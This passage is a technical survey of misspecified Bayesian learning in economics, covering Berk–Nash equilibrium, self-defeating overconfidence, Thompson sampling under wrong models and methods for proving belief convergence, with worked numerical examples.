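So far, the agent has faced the same problem in every round. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) adds a state that the agent's actions alter, such as its wealth. The misfit now has a weight for each combination of state and action. Equilibrium also has a third condition, stationarity, which requires the state frequencies to match those that the agent's behaviour produces.

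In one of their examples, a success is worth 1. High effort always succeeds but reduces the payoff by 0.4, so it earns 0.6. Low effort has no such penalty, but it succeeds with probability 0.7 after a success and only 0.2 after a failure. The agent wrongly believes that low effort has a single success rate. If it made a high effort except for occasional lapses, those lapses would follow successes and succeed 70% of the time, so low effort would look better. If it always made a low effort, it would succeed only 40% of the time, and high effort would look better.

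In equilibrium, the agent makes a low effort in half of the rounds. 80% of those rounds follow a success, so low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and low and high effort look equally good to the agent. It earns 0.60 per round. If it knew the truth, it would make a high effort only after failures and earn 0.68.

States also complicate the link between learning and equilibrium. The definition of Berk–Nash equilibrium treats the agent's final belief as fixed, but a Bayesian learner would update if it tried something new, and anticipating that update can make a plan look worse. Suppose a key either always opens a door or never does, each with probability 0.5. An agent that treated each try as an independent 50% chance would put the probability of getting through within two tries at 0.75. The correct figure is 0.5, because if the first try fails, the second will too.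 A Bayesian might therefore reject a plan that looks optimal under a fixed belief, and could stay in a steady state that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Esponda and Pouzo show that this can happen even when the model is correctly specified. They prove that steady states are equilibria if any one of three conditions holds: the agent believes the current state does not affect what follows, as in the effort task; the best-fitting hypotheses agree about every action in every state; or the agent keeps visiting every state.

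### Overconfidence that feeds on itself

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is and learns about something else that affects its results. In a version of one of the paper's examples, average output is (1 + a)θ, where 1 is the agent's true ability, a is its effort and θ is the return, which is 3. The agent doesn't know θ and is certain that its ability is 2, so it believes that average output is (2 + a)θ. Effort costs a²/2. To maximize average output minus this cost, the agent sets a equal to its estimate of θ. The best effort is 3, the true value of θ.

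Suppose the agent starts with the correct estimate of 3 and keeps its effort constant after each revision until its average output is clear:

| Effort | Output the agent expects | True average output | New estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 15.00 | 12.00 | 2.40 |
| 2.40 | 10.56 | 10.20 | 2.32 |
| 2.32 | 10.01 | 9.95 | 2.31 |
| 2.30 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 2.30 |

The agent can't attribute the disappointing output of 12 to its ability, so it concludes that the return is 12/5 = 2.4 and cuts its effort by 0.6. It expects output to fall by 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44, but output falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the agent takes the further shortfall as more evidence of a low return. Its estimate stops falling where (2 + θ)θ = 3(1 + θ), at about 2.30, and by then its payoff has fallen from 7.50 to 7.26.

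Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because acting on what it learns makes the agent's belief less accurate. If its effort had stayed at 3, its estimate would have stopped at 2.4. They also prove that the belief of an agent that updates after every observation converges to the one in the table, if effort and the possible returns are bounded.

At the end the agent predicts its average output correctly, so its belief is consistent with the outcomes of its actions even though its model is misspecified. The belief also passes a stricter test, because in the long run the differences between the agent's past results and its predictions have exactly the distribution it expects of the noise. Only a change in effort would reveal the error. At an effort of 3, the agent would expect an output of 11.51 but get 12 on average.

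The damage can be much larger than the initial error. In another of their examples, output is the agent's ability plus an unknown quality of the environment, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch between the agent's action and that quality. Ability and quality are both 0, but the agent believes its ability is 1. If the loss is close to 0.5 per unit of mismatch, the agent ends up believing that the quality is about −2 and loses about 1 per round. If the loss is 0.9 per unit, it ends up at about −10 and loses about 9. A higher loss per unit leaves the agent further from the right action because its mistakes reduce output more and it attributes the reduction to the environment.

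Underconfidence does much less harm. If the agent in this example believes its ability is −1, output is higher than it expects, so it overestimates the environment. The resulting mistakes reduce output, which corrects part of the overestimate. With a loss of 0.9 per unit, its belief about the environment settles at about 0.53 and it loses about 0.47 per round.

An overconfident agent may also give up too easily. The agent in the table at first expected a payoff of 10.5 and now correctly expects 7.26. If another job paid 7.40, it would leave, although it could earn 7.50 by staying and working harder. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why overconfident executives so often pursue new ventures.

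These results depend on how ability enters the problem. If output depended on effort and on the total ability of the agent and a teammate, the data couldn't separate the two abilities. The agent would then underestimate the teammate by exactly as much as it overestimated itself, so it would get the total right and choose the best effort.

Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption that the agent never doubts its own ability by arguing that people strongly resist lowering their opinion of themselves. They also show that an agent that starts with an open mind can reach the same final belief if it judges its own contribution with a bias. Even a willingness to doubt might not correct the error. To the agent that never doubts itself, output is a straight line in effort, with a true intercept of 3 and a slope of 3. Its final belief amounts to an intercept of 4.61 and a slope of 2.30, which gives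 the right average output at the effort it chooses. Kaji and colleagues' advertiser could revise both the intercept and the slope and still ended up with errors of this kind.

### Choosing among equally good explanations

The coin rates 0.25 and 0.75 tie although they make different predictions, so chance favours first one and then the other. Hypotheses can also tie because they make the same predictions. Outcomes then cannot favour one over another, and Berk's theorem guarantees only that the posterior concentrates on the set of tied hypotheses. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that when the hypotheses form a continuum, the posterior may still select among them, because some have more near-equivalents than others.

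In Jin's main example, a worker whose career has stalled considers different levels of ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The worker observes two measures of performance, each with normal noise of variance 1, and believes that their averages are q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known threshold, here 0.5. Both averages are actually 0. The divergence of a hypothesis is

½q² [(c − 0.5)² + (q − c)²]

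This is zero in two cases. In the first, which Jin calls self-blame, the worker has no ability, so circumstances don't matter. In the second, circumstance-blame, ability and circumstances are both exactly 0.5 and their effects cancel. Self-blame is a line in the square of possible hypotheses, and circumstance-blame is a single point.

After t observations, the posterior still gives substantial weight to hypotheses whose divergence is within about 1/t of the minimum. Near the line, these hypotheses form a strip whose width and area are both proportional to 1/√t. Near the point, they form a disc whose radius is proportional to 1/√t, so its area is proportional to 1/t. Let V(ε) be the volume of the hypotheses near θ whose divergence is within ε of the minimum. The local learning coefficient λ is the exponent for which V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ. It is 1/2 for self-blame (the line) and 1 for circumstance-blame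 (the point).

Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on those best-fitting hypotheses that have the smallest coefficient, so the worker comes to believe in self-blame even though circumstance-blame fits the data equally well. The odds in favor of self-blame grow only like √t. With a uniform prior, and ignoring sampling noise, they are about even after 100 observations, 10 to 1 after 10,000 and 100 to 1 after a million.

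The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Jin interprets the coefficient as a form of Occam's razor. Self-blame needs one coincidence, q = 0, and circumstance-blame needs two, c = 0.5 and q = c. The coefficient also depends on how exactly each coincidence must hold. If the predicted averages are q(c − d)ᵏ and q(q − c)ᵏ, small departures from the circumstance-blame point change the predictions less as k increases, and the coefficient there is 1/k. The two explanations tie at k = 2, and the posterior favours circumstance-blame from k = 3 on.

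The preference also depends on the kind of prior. Jin assumes a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which gives each point a probability of zero. A worker whose prior gave the exact point (0.5, 0.5) any positive probability would come to believe in circumstance-blame instead, because that probability would not shrink as the strip around the line narrowed.

The selection matters for an acting agent because hypotheses that agree about one action can disagree about another. Jin calls an action a singular equilibrium if it maximizes the present payoff under some belief confined to the best-fitting hypotheses with the smallest coefficient for that action. Every singular equilibrium is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but some Berk–Nash equilibria are not singular. Jin proves that if an agent has a positive probability of settling permanently on an action, that action must be a singular equilibrium,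 even if the agent is forward-looking.

Sometimes none exists. Suppose the worker is a scientist who can stay in research or move into management, and the true values of q and c are both 0.5. Staying pays q(q − 0.5) on average, which is 0. The worker believes that scientific ability is a handicap in management. The two measures there average 2(0.5 − q) and c − 0.5, and the payoff is their sum minus a moving cost of 0.2, or −0.2. The model is correctly specified, and staying is the better choice.

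While the scientist stays in research, however, the posterior shifts towards self-blame. With q = 0, management would yield 0.3 + c, so the scientist eventually switches to management. The results there fit only q = c = 0.5, so the scientist learns the truth and returns to research, where the posterior gradually shifts towards self-blame again. Neither action is optimal under the belief it produces.

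This does not contradict Easley and Kiefer's convergence theorem, because the point (0.5, 0.5) is one of the exceptions with zero prior probability that the theorem allows. The scientist is certain in advance that no such cycle will occur.

A rough calculation suggests that the cycle also slows down. Each round in management typically multiplies the odds of the truth against self-blame by about 1.6, while research shifts them back only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds spent there. The total time in research must therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 to offset each further round in management. The moves become rarer and the average loss from them goes to zero, but the scientist's beliefs never settle.

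## Three long-run patterns under a wrong model

The scientist's beliefs never settle because two explanations fit the research results equally well. Beliefs can also keep changing without such a tie, if acting on either hypothesis produces data that favour the other. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out when this happens to a Thompson sampling agent with two options and two hypotheses. Such an agent acts on a hypothesis drawn from its posterior.

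If the same option is best under both hypotheses, the agent always takes it, and Berk's theorem identifies the hypothesis on which the posterior concentrates. If option A is best under θ₁ and option B is best under θ₂, the long-run outcome depends on which hypothesis each option's data favour.

### Which way the evidence points

Suppose an option's outcomes are normal with variance 1 and true mean g, while θ₁ predicts a mean of m₁ and θ₂ a mean of m₂. An outcome y changes the log-odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by

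[(y − m₂)² − (y − m₁)²] / 2 = (m₁ − m₂) × (y − (m₁ + m₂)/2)

The average of y is g, so the average change, or drift, is

Δ = (m₁ − m₂) × (g − (m₁ + m₂)/2)

The expected change in the log odds of θ₁ over θ₂ is positive if the true mean is closer to θ₁'s prediction and negative if it is closer to θ₂'s. It equals θ₂'s KL divergence at that option minus θ₁'s. The change has variance (m₁ − m₂)², so it varies more when the two predictions are further apart.

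Let p be the agent's probability for θ₁. Thompson sampling takes A with probability p, so the average change in a round is

p Δ(A) + (1 − p) Δ(B)

The signs of Δ(A) and Δ(B) determine the long-run pattern. Dai and colleagues use normal outcomes to get explicit formulas, but their classification requires only these signs and some limits on how widely the log-likelihood ratios vary.

For example, suppose someone believes that one of two restaurants is good, with an average rating of 1, and the other is bad, with an average of −1, but doesn't know which is which. If both are actually fairly good, a visit to either one is evidence that it is the good one. If both are rather bad, a visit to either one is evidence that the other is the good one. If one is good and the other bad, a visit to either one supports the same hypothesis.

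Dai and colleagues simulated an agent with these two hypotheses under three pairs of true means, running each case 300 times for 500 rounds. With true means of 0.6 and 0.2, the agent became certain of one hypothesis in some runs and of the other in the rest. With −0.2 and −0.6, its belief kept fluctuating. With 0.7 and −0.7, its belief converged to the hypothesis that the first option is the good one. The agent had the same model in all three cases, so it could not have predicted which pattern would occur.

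The next three examples instead keep the truth fixed and change the hypotheses. Option A has an average reward of 1 and option B has an average reward of 1.5, so the agent loses 0.5 on average each time it chooses A. Each pair in the table gives the predicted means of A and B.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Long-run belief | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | −1.125 | Certain of θ₁ or θ₂, depending on chance | 0.5 or 0 |
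| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 2 | 2 | Certain of θ₁ | 0.5 |
| (3, 1.5) | (1, 3) | −2 | 1.125 | Never settles | 0.18 |

### Recommendations that support themselves

With the hypotheses (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), each hypothesis gives the correct value for the option it recommends and too low a value for the other. Taking A raises the log-odds of θ₁ by 0.5 on average, and taking B lowers them by 1.125. These effects balance when p is 1.125/1.625, or 0.69. Above that value the log-odds tend to rise, which makes the agent take A more often, and below it they tend to fall.

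Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming and prove that p converges to 1 or 0, each with positive probability. The drift of the log-odds points away from the balance point on both sides, so the log-odds eventually leave any bounded range and don't return. Both limits are Berk–Nash equilibria. In this example they are also self-confirming beliefs in the stricter sense, because the hypothesis the agent comes to believe correctly predicts the outcomes of the only option it still takes.

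An agent that starts at p = 0.5 is below the balance point, so the drift favours θ₂, but a few good results from A can push its belief above that point. The probability that θ₁ wins has no simple formula, but Dai and colleagues show that it solves an equation in which the probability at any belief equals its average over the beliefs the agent may hold one round later. Solving this equation numerically for the example gives about one in three for an agent that starts at 0.5, and about nine in ten for one that starts at 0.95. An appendix to their paper gives the balance point, 0.69, as the probability that θ₁ wins. That can't be right, because the probability depends on the starting belief and falls as the balance point rises.

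If the posterior converges to θ₁, the agent loses 0.5 per round forever. The randomness in Thompson sampling doesn't prevent this, because the probability of drawing θ₂ shrinks exponentially as p approaches 1, so the agent takes B only finitely many times.

Even an agent that never stops exploring can get stuck. Dai and colleagues discuss the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Suppose the agent picks at random in 10% of rounds. When it favours A, it takes A in 95% of rounds and B in 5%, so the log-odds of θ₁ rise by 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.125 = 0.42 per round. The agent becomes certain of θ₁ even though it keeps sampling B and sees an average of 1.5 where θ₁ predicts 0. This happens because the alternative, θ₂, is wrong about A, and the agent has far more data on A. To prevent this, it would have to take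 B in more than 31% of rounds even while believing that A is better.

If the model were correctly specified, the agent would have found the truth by taking both options regularly. Here neither hypothesis is right about both options, so more data on B only changes how much each hypothesis's errors count.

### A better fit and a worse recommendation

With the hypotheses (1, 0) and (3, 4), θ₁ has the smaller divergence at both options. It is right about A and underestimates B by 1.5, while θ₂ overestimates A by 2 and B by 2.5. Both drifts are 2, so the log-odds of θ₁ rise by 2 per round on average, whatever the agent does. Dai and colleagues call this uniform dominance. The random deviations from the drift average out over time, so p converges to 1 with probability one.

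But θ₂ correctly ranks B above A, because it overestimates both options by similar amounts. Updating favours the hypothesis with the more accurate predictions, but the agent's payoff depends on ranking the options correctly. Learning therefore makes this agent worse off. At p = 0.5 it takes A half the time and loses 0.25 per round, but once it is certain of θ₁ it always takes A and loses 0.5. A different exploration rule would not help, since data from either option favour θ₁.

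A summary table in the paper gives an average loss of zero for uniform dominance, which is correct only if the winning hypothesis leads the agent to choose the better option. Otherwise, the paper's general formula for regret (the payoff lost compared with always taking the best option) gives 0.5 here.

If one of the two hypotheses were true, its divergence would be zero for both options, so neither option's data could favour the other hypothesis on average. Dominance by a false hypothesis is therefore impossible when the model is correctly specified, and so are the other two patterns.

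### Recommendations that undermine themselves

With the hypotheses (3, 1.5) and (1, 3), each hypothesis is exactly right about the option with the lower predicted outcome and overestimates the other. When the agent takes A, θ₁ predicts 3, but the average outcome is 1, as θ₂ predicts. When it takes B, θ₂ predicts 3, but the average is 1.5, as θ₁ predicts.

Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5, draws θ₁ and takes A. A's average outcome, 1, lowers the log-odds by 2, so p falls to 0.12. The agent will now probably take B. Two average outcomes of B raise p to 0.29 and then to 0.56, which makes A the more likely choice again. Real outcomes vary around their means, so the belief moves less regularly, but near either extreme it always moves back toward the middle on average.

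Dai and colleagues call this case self-defeating. They prove that the belief never converges, although its probability distribution does. For any starting belief, the probability that p lies in a given range approaches a fixed value, which is positive for every range between 0 and 1. The agent will therefore be nearly certain of θ₁ at some times and nearly certain of θ₂ at others, however long it runs. The proof tracks the squared distance between the log-odds and their balance point. When this distance is large, the drift reduces it by more than the noise increases it, so the log-odds keep returning to a bounded range.

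The long-run frequency of A follows from the drifts alone. Since the log-odds do not grow in either direction, their average change over many rounds must be zero. If the agent takes A in a share α of rounds,

−2α + 1.125(1 − α) = 0

which gives α = 0.36. In every 25 rounds, about nine choices of A lower the log-odds by 18 in total and about 16 choices of B raise them by 18. The agent loses 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 per round. It earns 1.32 on average, only slightly more than the 1.25 it would earn by tossing a coin, but more than an agent that becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis.

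The frequency doesn't depend on Thompson sampling. A myopic agent would take A whenever p is above 4/7, where the two expected payoffs are equal. Its log-odds would also move back and forth without growing, so it too would take A in 36% of rounds. Dai and colleagues note more generally that other rules based on the posterior change how strongly the agent responds to its beliefs, but not the drift of each option.

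They place this pattern outside the Berk–Nash framework, since neither the action nor the belief settles. A mixed Berk–Nash equilibrium still exists and matches the 36% frequency, because the two hypotheses fit equally well at that frequency, but it does not match the beliefs. Its belief is fixed at 4/7, while under Thompson sampling the belief ranges over all values between 0 and 1 and averages 0.36 in the long run, because the agent takes A exactly as often as it draws θ₁.

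### A monopolist that cannot keep its price

In 1991, the economist Yaw Nyarko had found beliefs that undermine themselves in a model of a monopolist learning about demand. Esponda and Pouzo recount that the price converges to the optimum if the monopolist's model is correctly specified, but never converges in Nyarko's misspecified example. The monopolist is myopic and has a continuum of hypotheses, so the pattern requires neither Thompson sampling nor a choice between just two hypotheses.

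In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that average sales at price x are α − βx, with normal noise of variance 1. True average sales are 42 − 4x, but the monopolist considers only values of α from 33 to 40 and β from 3 to 3.5. Some of these values give the correct average sales at one of the two prices, but none do so at both.

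| | Sales at 2 | Sales at 10 | Revenue at 2 | Revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: 42 − 4x | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Belief after always charging 2: 40 − 3x | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| A belief after always charging 10: 37 − 3.5x | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Equilibrium belief: 40 − (10/3)x | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the monopolist always charged 2, the only line in its model that gives sales of 34 at that price would be 40 − 3x. That line is too flat and predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist would raise its price.

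If the monopolist always charged 10, several lines with slopes from 3.1 to 3.5 would fit its sales of 2 equally well. These lines predict sales between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, so revenue would be at least 53.6, compared with 20 at the high price. The monopolist would therefore cut its price, whatever weight it gave to each line. So neither price can be a steady state.

In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in one round out of 36. For the two prices to look equally good, the best-fitting line must satisfy 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β. When the monopolist rarely charges 10, the best fit within the limits on α and β puts α at its upper limit of 40, so β must be 10/3.

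This line underestimates sales at the low price by 2/3 and overestimates them at the high price by 14/3. Raising β lowers the prediction by 2 units per unit of β at the low price, and by 10 at the high price. It therefore makes the first error worse and reduces the second. At the best-fitting slope, the two effects must cancel once each is weighted by how often the monopolist charges that price:

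35 × (2/3) × 2 = 1 × (14/3) × 10

Both sides are 46.7, which confirms the frequency of 1/36.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that the share of rounds in which the monopolist charges 10 converges to 1/36 with probability one. Their proof uses a differential inclusion, which tracks the frequencies in continuous time. The monopolist never randomizes. In each round it charges the price that looks better, and it keeps switching because a long run of either price makes the other look better. Its revenue averages 66.7, slightly less than the 68 it would earn by always charging 2. Sales at both prices remain visibly different from what the equilibrium belief predicts, but the monopolist never considers a line outside its model.

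The price changes in this example do not reflect any change in demand. Dai and colleagues warn that a firm using Thompson sampling to set prices could see persistent price variation like this, which more data would not reduce. They suggest checking whether the firm's candidate demand models imply different best prices, and which model fits the data best at each price. This check requires a good estimate of true demand at each of those prices, so a firm that has charged only one of them can't do it.

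### More than two hypotheses

With more hypotheses, Dai and colleagues choose one as a reference and track the log-odds of each of the others against it. Each option has a list of drifts, one for each log-odds, and the average change in a round is the average of these lists, weighted by the agent's probability of taking each option. They first check whether any mixture of the recommended options makes every average change zero.

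If no mixture does, the belief moves towards excluding at least one hypothesis. The excluded hypotheses then have almost no influence on what the agent does, so the same check applies to the ones that remain. Suppose we add (5, 6) to the hypotheses (3, 1.5) and (1, 3). Its divergence is 8 at A and about 10 at B, while the other two never exceed 2 at either option. The probability of (5, 6) goes to zero, and each of the other two continues to lead the agent to the option whose results favour the other. In other cases, which group of hypotheses survives depends on chance, and the agent may then settle on one of them or keep moving among several.

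For all the hypotheses to remain in play, there must be a balance among them, but a balance is not enough. The hypotheses (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) have a balance at p = 0.69, and the agent moves away from it. Dai and colleagues give two conditions under which the belief keeps returning. The first is that the average change points back towards the balance from every other belief, which is hard to check in advance. The second is a condition on the matrix of drifts, which is easier to check but also requires the noise in the log-odds to be small relative to the drifts. Neither condition is necessary. In the example with (3, 1.5) and (1, 3), the noise is about five times the limit, but the belief still keeps returning. Dai and colleagues leave some cases unclassified and suggest that cycles or more irregular behaviour could occur there.

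They also calculate how often a balance would exist if the drifts were random, with an independent list for each hypothesis and positive and negative values equally likely. A balance needs a mixture in which every weight is positive. The equations for zero average change determine the weights up to a common factor, and for M hypotheses all 2^M patterns of signs are equally likely. Only the two patterns in which all the signs agree give a valid mixture, so the probability of a balance is 2^(1 − M), which is one half for two hypotheses and 1 in 512 for ten. Real hypotheses may be related in ways that this calculation ignores, but it suggests that an agent with many hypotheses will usually eliminate most of them.

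The number of options also limits how many hypotheses an agent's beliefs can keep moving among. If they keep moving among m hypotheses, all m must fit equally well on average in the long run, which imposes m − 1 equations. With k options, only k − 1 of the agent's choice frequencies can vary freely. So except by coincidence, m can be at most k, and an agent with two options will end up with at most two hypotheses.

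### Losses in the long run

When the model is correctly specified, the total regret of Thompson sampling typically grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average regret goes to zero. Dai and colleagues show that under misspecification the expected average regret approaches the average shortfall from the best option, with each option weighted by its long-run frequency. This is zero only if the agent almost always takes the best option in the long run. If beliefs never settle and different options are best under the surviving hypotheses, the agent keeps taking at least one inferior option in a fixed share of rounds, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

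Some guarantees hold whichever pattern applies. Dai (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, considers a finite set of hypotheses and calls a hypothesis dominated if another fits better by at least a fixed margin at every option. Under Thompson sampling, the expected posterior probability of the dominated hypotheses shrinks exponentially. The proof works because the odds of a dominated hypothesis against the better-fitting one fall on average in every round, whichever option the agent takes. Dai also proves that the average loss stays below a constant. This guarantee is weak, because any policy satisfies it when the options' average payoffs lie within a bounded range.

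Dai simulates an agent that believes its reward is a quadratic function of its action, with a single smooth peak. The true function is the same except that the reward drops sharply in a narrow range around the peak, so the model is wrong about the very actions the agent would choose by following it. The most probable hypothesis did not settle on one set of coefficients, and different runs ended near different values. The average loss did not go to zero either, though Dai describes it as relatively robust compared with the loss under a correct model.

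## Proving that beliefs settle or that they do not

The probabilities in Doob's theorem are the ones the agent assigns. If every hypothesis is false, an event that the agent considers certain can have a true probability of zero. For example, an agent that considers only the heads rates 0.25 and 0.75 is certain that the long-run share of heads will be one of these two numbers, but if the coin is fair, the share will be 0.5. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that the theorem does not help when the model is misspecified.

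When θ* is true, the odds of a rival against θ* stay the same on average from one round to the next, because the true probabilities cancel the denominator of the likelihood ratio. With the fair coin, neither 0.75 nor 0.25 matches the true probability, so this cancellation doesn't happen. Each flip multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by 3 or by 1/3, so on average they grow by a factor of 5/3, and so do the odds of 0.25 against 0.75.

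Economists have therefore developed other proofs, which follow the agent's actions, the share of rounds it gives to each action, or its beliefs.

### Following actions

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, ask which single actions an agent can settle on. They assume that there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and that each hypothesis allows exactly the outcomes that can occur. The prior must not put too little probability near any hypothesis in the model. Finite models meet this condition, as do densities that stay above some positive number. The agent may be myopic or forward-looking.

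A Berk–Nash equilibrium action must be optimal under some belief about its best-fitting hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent can settle on an action only if the action meets a stricter condition. They group the best-fitting hypotheses by what they predict for the action. For each group, the action must be optimal for a myopic agent under some belief confined to that group.

To see why, suppose the agent took the action forever. The observed outcome frequencies would keep fluctuating around the true ones, by about 1/√t after t rounds. They would tilt towards any given group infinitely often, by enough to make the agent nearly certain of it. If the action were not optimal under such a belief, the agent would abandon the action.

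In one example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller believes they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. A myopic seller charges 4 when it thinks the lower range is more likely and 5 when it thinks the higher range is more likely.

| Price | True chance of a sale | Chance if values run from 0 to 8 | Chance if values run from 2 to 10 |
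|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

At a price of 5, the two ranges fit equally well. Each sale multiplies the odds of the higher range by 5/3 and each refusal divides them by 5/3, so the odds wander like those in the fair coin example. Eventually a run of refusals makes the lower range more likely, and the seller cuts its price to 4. At 4, the higher range is exactly right, so the seller comes to favor it again and raises the price back to 5. The seller never settles on 5, even though charging 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

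Fudenberg and colleagues also give a condition for an action to attract nearby beliefs. They call an action a uniformly strict equilibrium if it is the only myopic best reply to every belief confined to its best-fitting hypotheses. They prove that this is equivalent to uniform stability. An action is uniformly stable if, for any probability below one, such as 0.99, the agent settles on the action with at least that probability under every optimal policy, provided the prior puts enough weight on hypotheses whose predictions for the action are close enough to those of a best fit.

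The theorem holds for every discount factor below one. Near the best-fitting hypotheses, a uniformly strict action beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Experimenting there is worth less than this margin, because the agent is nearly sure that no alternative is better. The agent therefore takes the action, and the outcomes will probably keep its belief in the same region. Conversely, suppose some other action is at least as good under one of the best-fitting hypotheses. An agent that starts certain of that hypothesis never changes its belief, so it can take the other action forever.

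In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5 for option A and 0.7 for option B, always taking A and always taking B are both uniformly strict. The theorem shows that each attracts some beliefs, but it doesn't determine which one an agent with a given prior will reach. Even a uniformly strict action that is the only equilibrium can be unreachable from some priors.

Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out in a few cases. In one, the agent believes its actions have no effect on outcomes, so it interprets each outcome the same way whatever it did. A long enough run of outcomes typical of the equilibrium action will therefore bring its belief close to that action's best fit, and such a run can occur by chance under any actions.

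This method is of little use when actions never settle. The seller's price keeps changing, but a calculation shows that the number of rounds at a price of 4 grows only like the square root of the total number of rounds. The share of rounds at a price of 5 therefore goes to one. A proof about the frequencies of actions can establish this limit.

### Following action frequencies

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, also assume finitely many actions but allow continuous outcomes. The model must be closed and bounded, and its hypotheses must vary continuously and rule out nothing that occurs. The agent must choose its action based only on its belief, using a policy that meets a mild continuity condition that optimal policies satisfy.

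Let σₜ(a) be the share of the first t rounds in which the agent took action a. Then

σₜ₊₁(a) = σₜ(a) + [1ₜ₊₁(a) − σₜ(a)] / (t + 1)

where 1ₜ₊₁(a) is 1 if the agent takes a in round t + 1 and 0 otherwise. The next action depends on the agent's belief, which in turn depends on the whole history. Esponda and colleagues remove the belief from the problem by extending Berk's theorem. After many rounds, the posterior is concentrated near the hypotheses that best fit the data at the current frequencies σₜ, even if those frequencies are still changing. The frequencies alone then determine which actions can come next.

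Each round changes the frequencies by a smaller amount, so for large t their path is close to a smooth curve that satisfies

dσ/ds ∈ B(σ) − σ

Here B(σ) contains every mixture of actions that are each optimal under some belief about the best-fitting hypotheses for σ. The variable s is a slowed-down measure of time that equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or roughly log t, after t rounds. The formula is a differential inclusion, which, unlike a differential equation, can allow several directions of movement from one point. This is necessary because the agent may be indifferent between actions.

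Esponda and colleagues prove that the actual frequencies eventually stay as close as desired to some solution of the inclusion over any fixed stretch of the slowed-down clock. If every solution approaches a set of frequencies, and they all come close to it by a common time, then the actual frequencies converge to that set with probability one.

For the monopolist that can charge 2 or 10, the inclusion has a single variable, the share of rounds at the high price. This share rises when it is below 1/36 and falls when it is above. Suppose the monopolist has charged the high price in 50 of its first 100 rounds. On the approximating path, it then charges only the low price until the share reaches 1/36 at round 1,800. From round 100 to round 1,800, the clock advances by only ln 18, or about 2.9.

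The method cannot rule out convergence to an unstable point. In one mixed equilibrium, the agent takes option B in 30% of rounds and option A in the rest. If the share of B is slightly below 30%, the data favour the hypothesis under which A is better, and the share falls further. If it is slightly above 30%, the share rises further. At exactly 30%, the agent may be indifferent, and one solution of the inclusion stays there forever. The theorem guarantees only that the frequencies follow some solution, so they might follow this one.

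Because this is a self-confirming case, a myopic agent's log-odds eventually diverge in one direction, and the share of B goes to 0 or 1. For more general models, Esponda and Pouzo cite Robin Pemantle, who used the noise in such processes to show that the processes leave unstable points, and recent results by Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto that cover normal noise.

The inclusion is also hard to solve when there are many actions, although in models with a single unknown parameter one can often follow the best-fitting parameter instead. The frequencies may not converge, and Esponda and colleagues give examples in which they keep changing.

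### Following beliefs

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, recover a martingale argument by using a power of the posterior odds instead of the odds themselves. In the example with options A and B, A's true success rate is 0.5, while θ₁ puts it at 0.6 and θ₂ at 0.3. A success halves the odds of θ₂ against θ₁, and a failure multiplies them by 1.75. The odds therefore rise by 12.5% per round on average, even though the evidence favours θ₁ and the log odds fall by 0.067 on average.

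While the agent takes A, a success multiplies the cube root of the odds by 0.794 and a failure multiplies it by 1.205, for an average factor of 0.9994. The cube root therefore falls on average, and it can never be negative. Any quantity with these two properties converges with probability one, and the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k.

A myopic agent takes A as long as the odds of θ₂ against θ₁ are below 2 to 5. If the odds start at 1 to 2,500, they must grow a thousandfold before the agent stops taking A, which means their cube root must grow tenfold. The agent therefore keeps taking A forever with probability at least 90%, and if it does, it becomes certain of θ₁.

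In general, θ q-dominates θ′ at action a if

Σy Q(y | a) [Qθ′(y | a) / Qθ(y | a)]^q ≤ 1

for a positive number q. The left side is the average factor by which one round multiplies the qth power of the odds of θ′ against θ. If θ has the smaller KL divergence at an action, the inequality holds strictly for all small enough q. But the proof needs one value of q that works throughout a region of beliefs, and there may be none if the evidence becomes ever weaker as the agent approaches certainty. Frick and colleagues give an example in which a hypothesis has the smaller divergence at every belief close to certainty of it, yet the agent's belief always moves away. The logarithm of the odds falls on average there too, but it has no lower limit, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

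Their main theorem concerns certainty of a hypothesis θ. It assumes finitely many hypotheses, likelihood ratios that are not too often extreme, and outcome distributions that vary continuously with the belief near certainty. The agent may have a continuum of actions. There are two parts:

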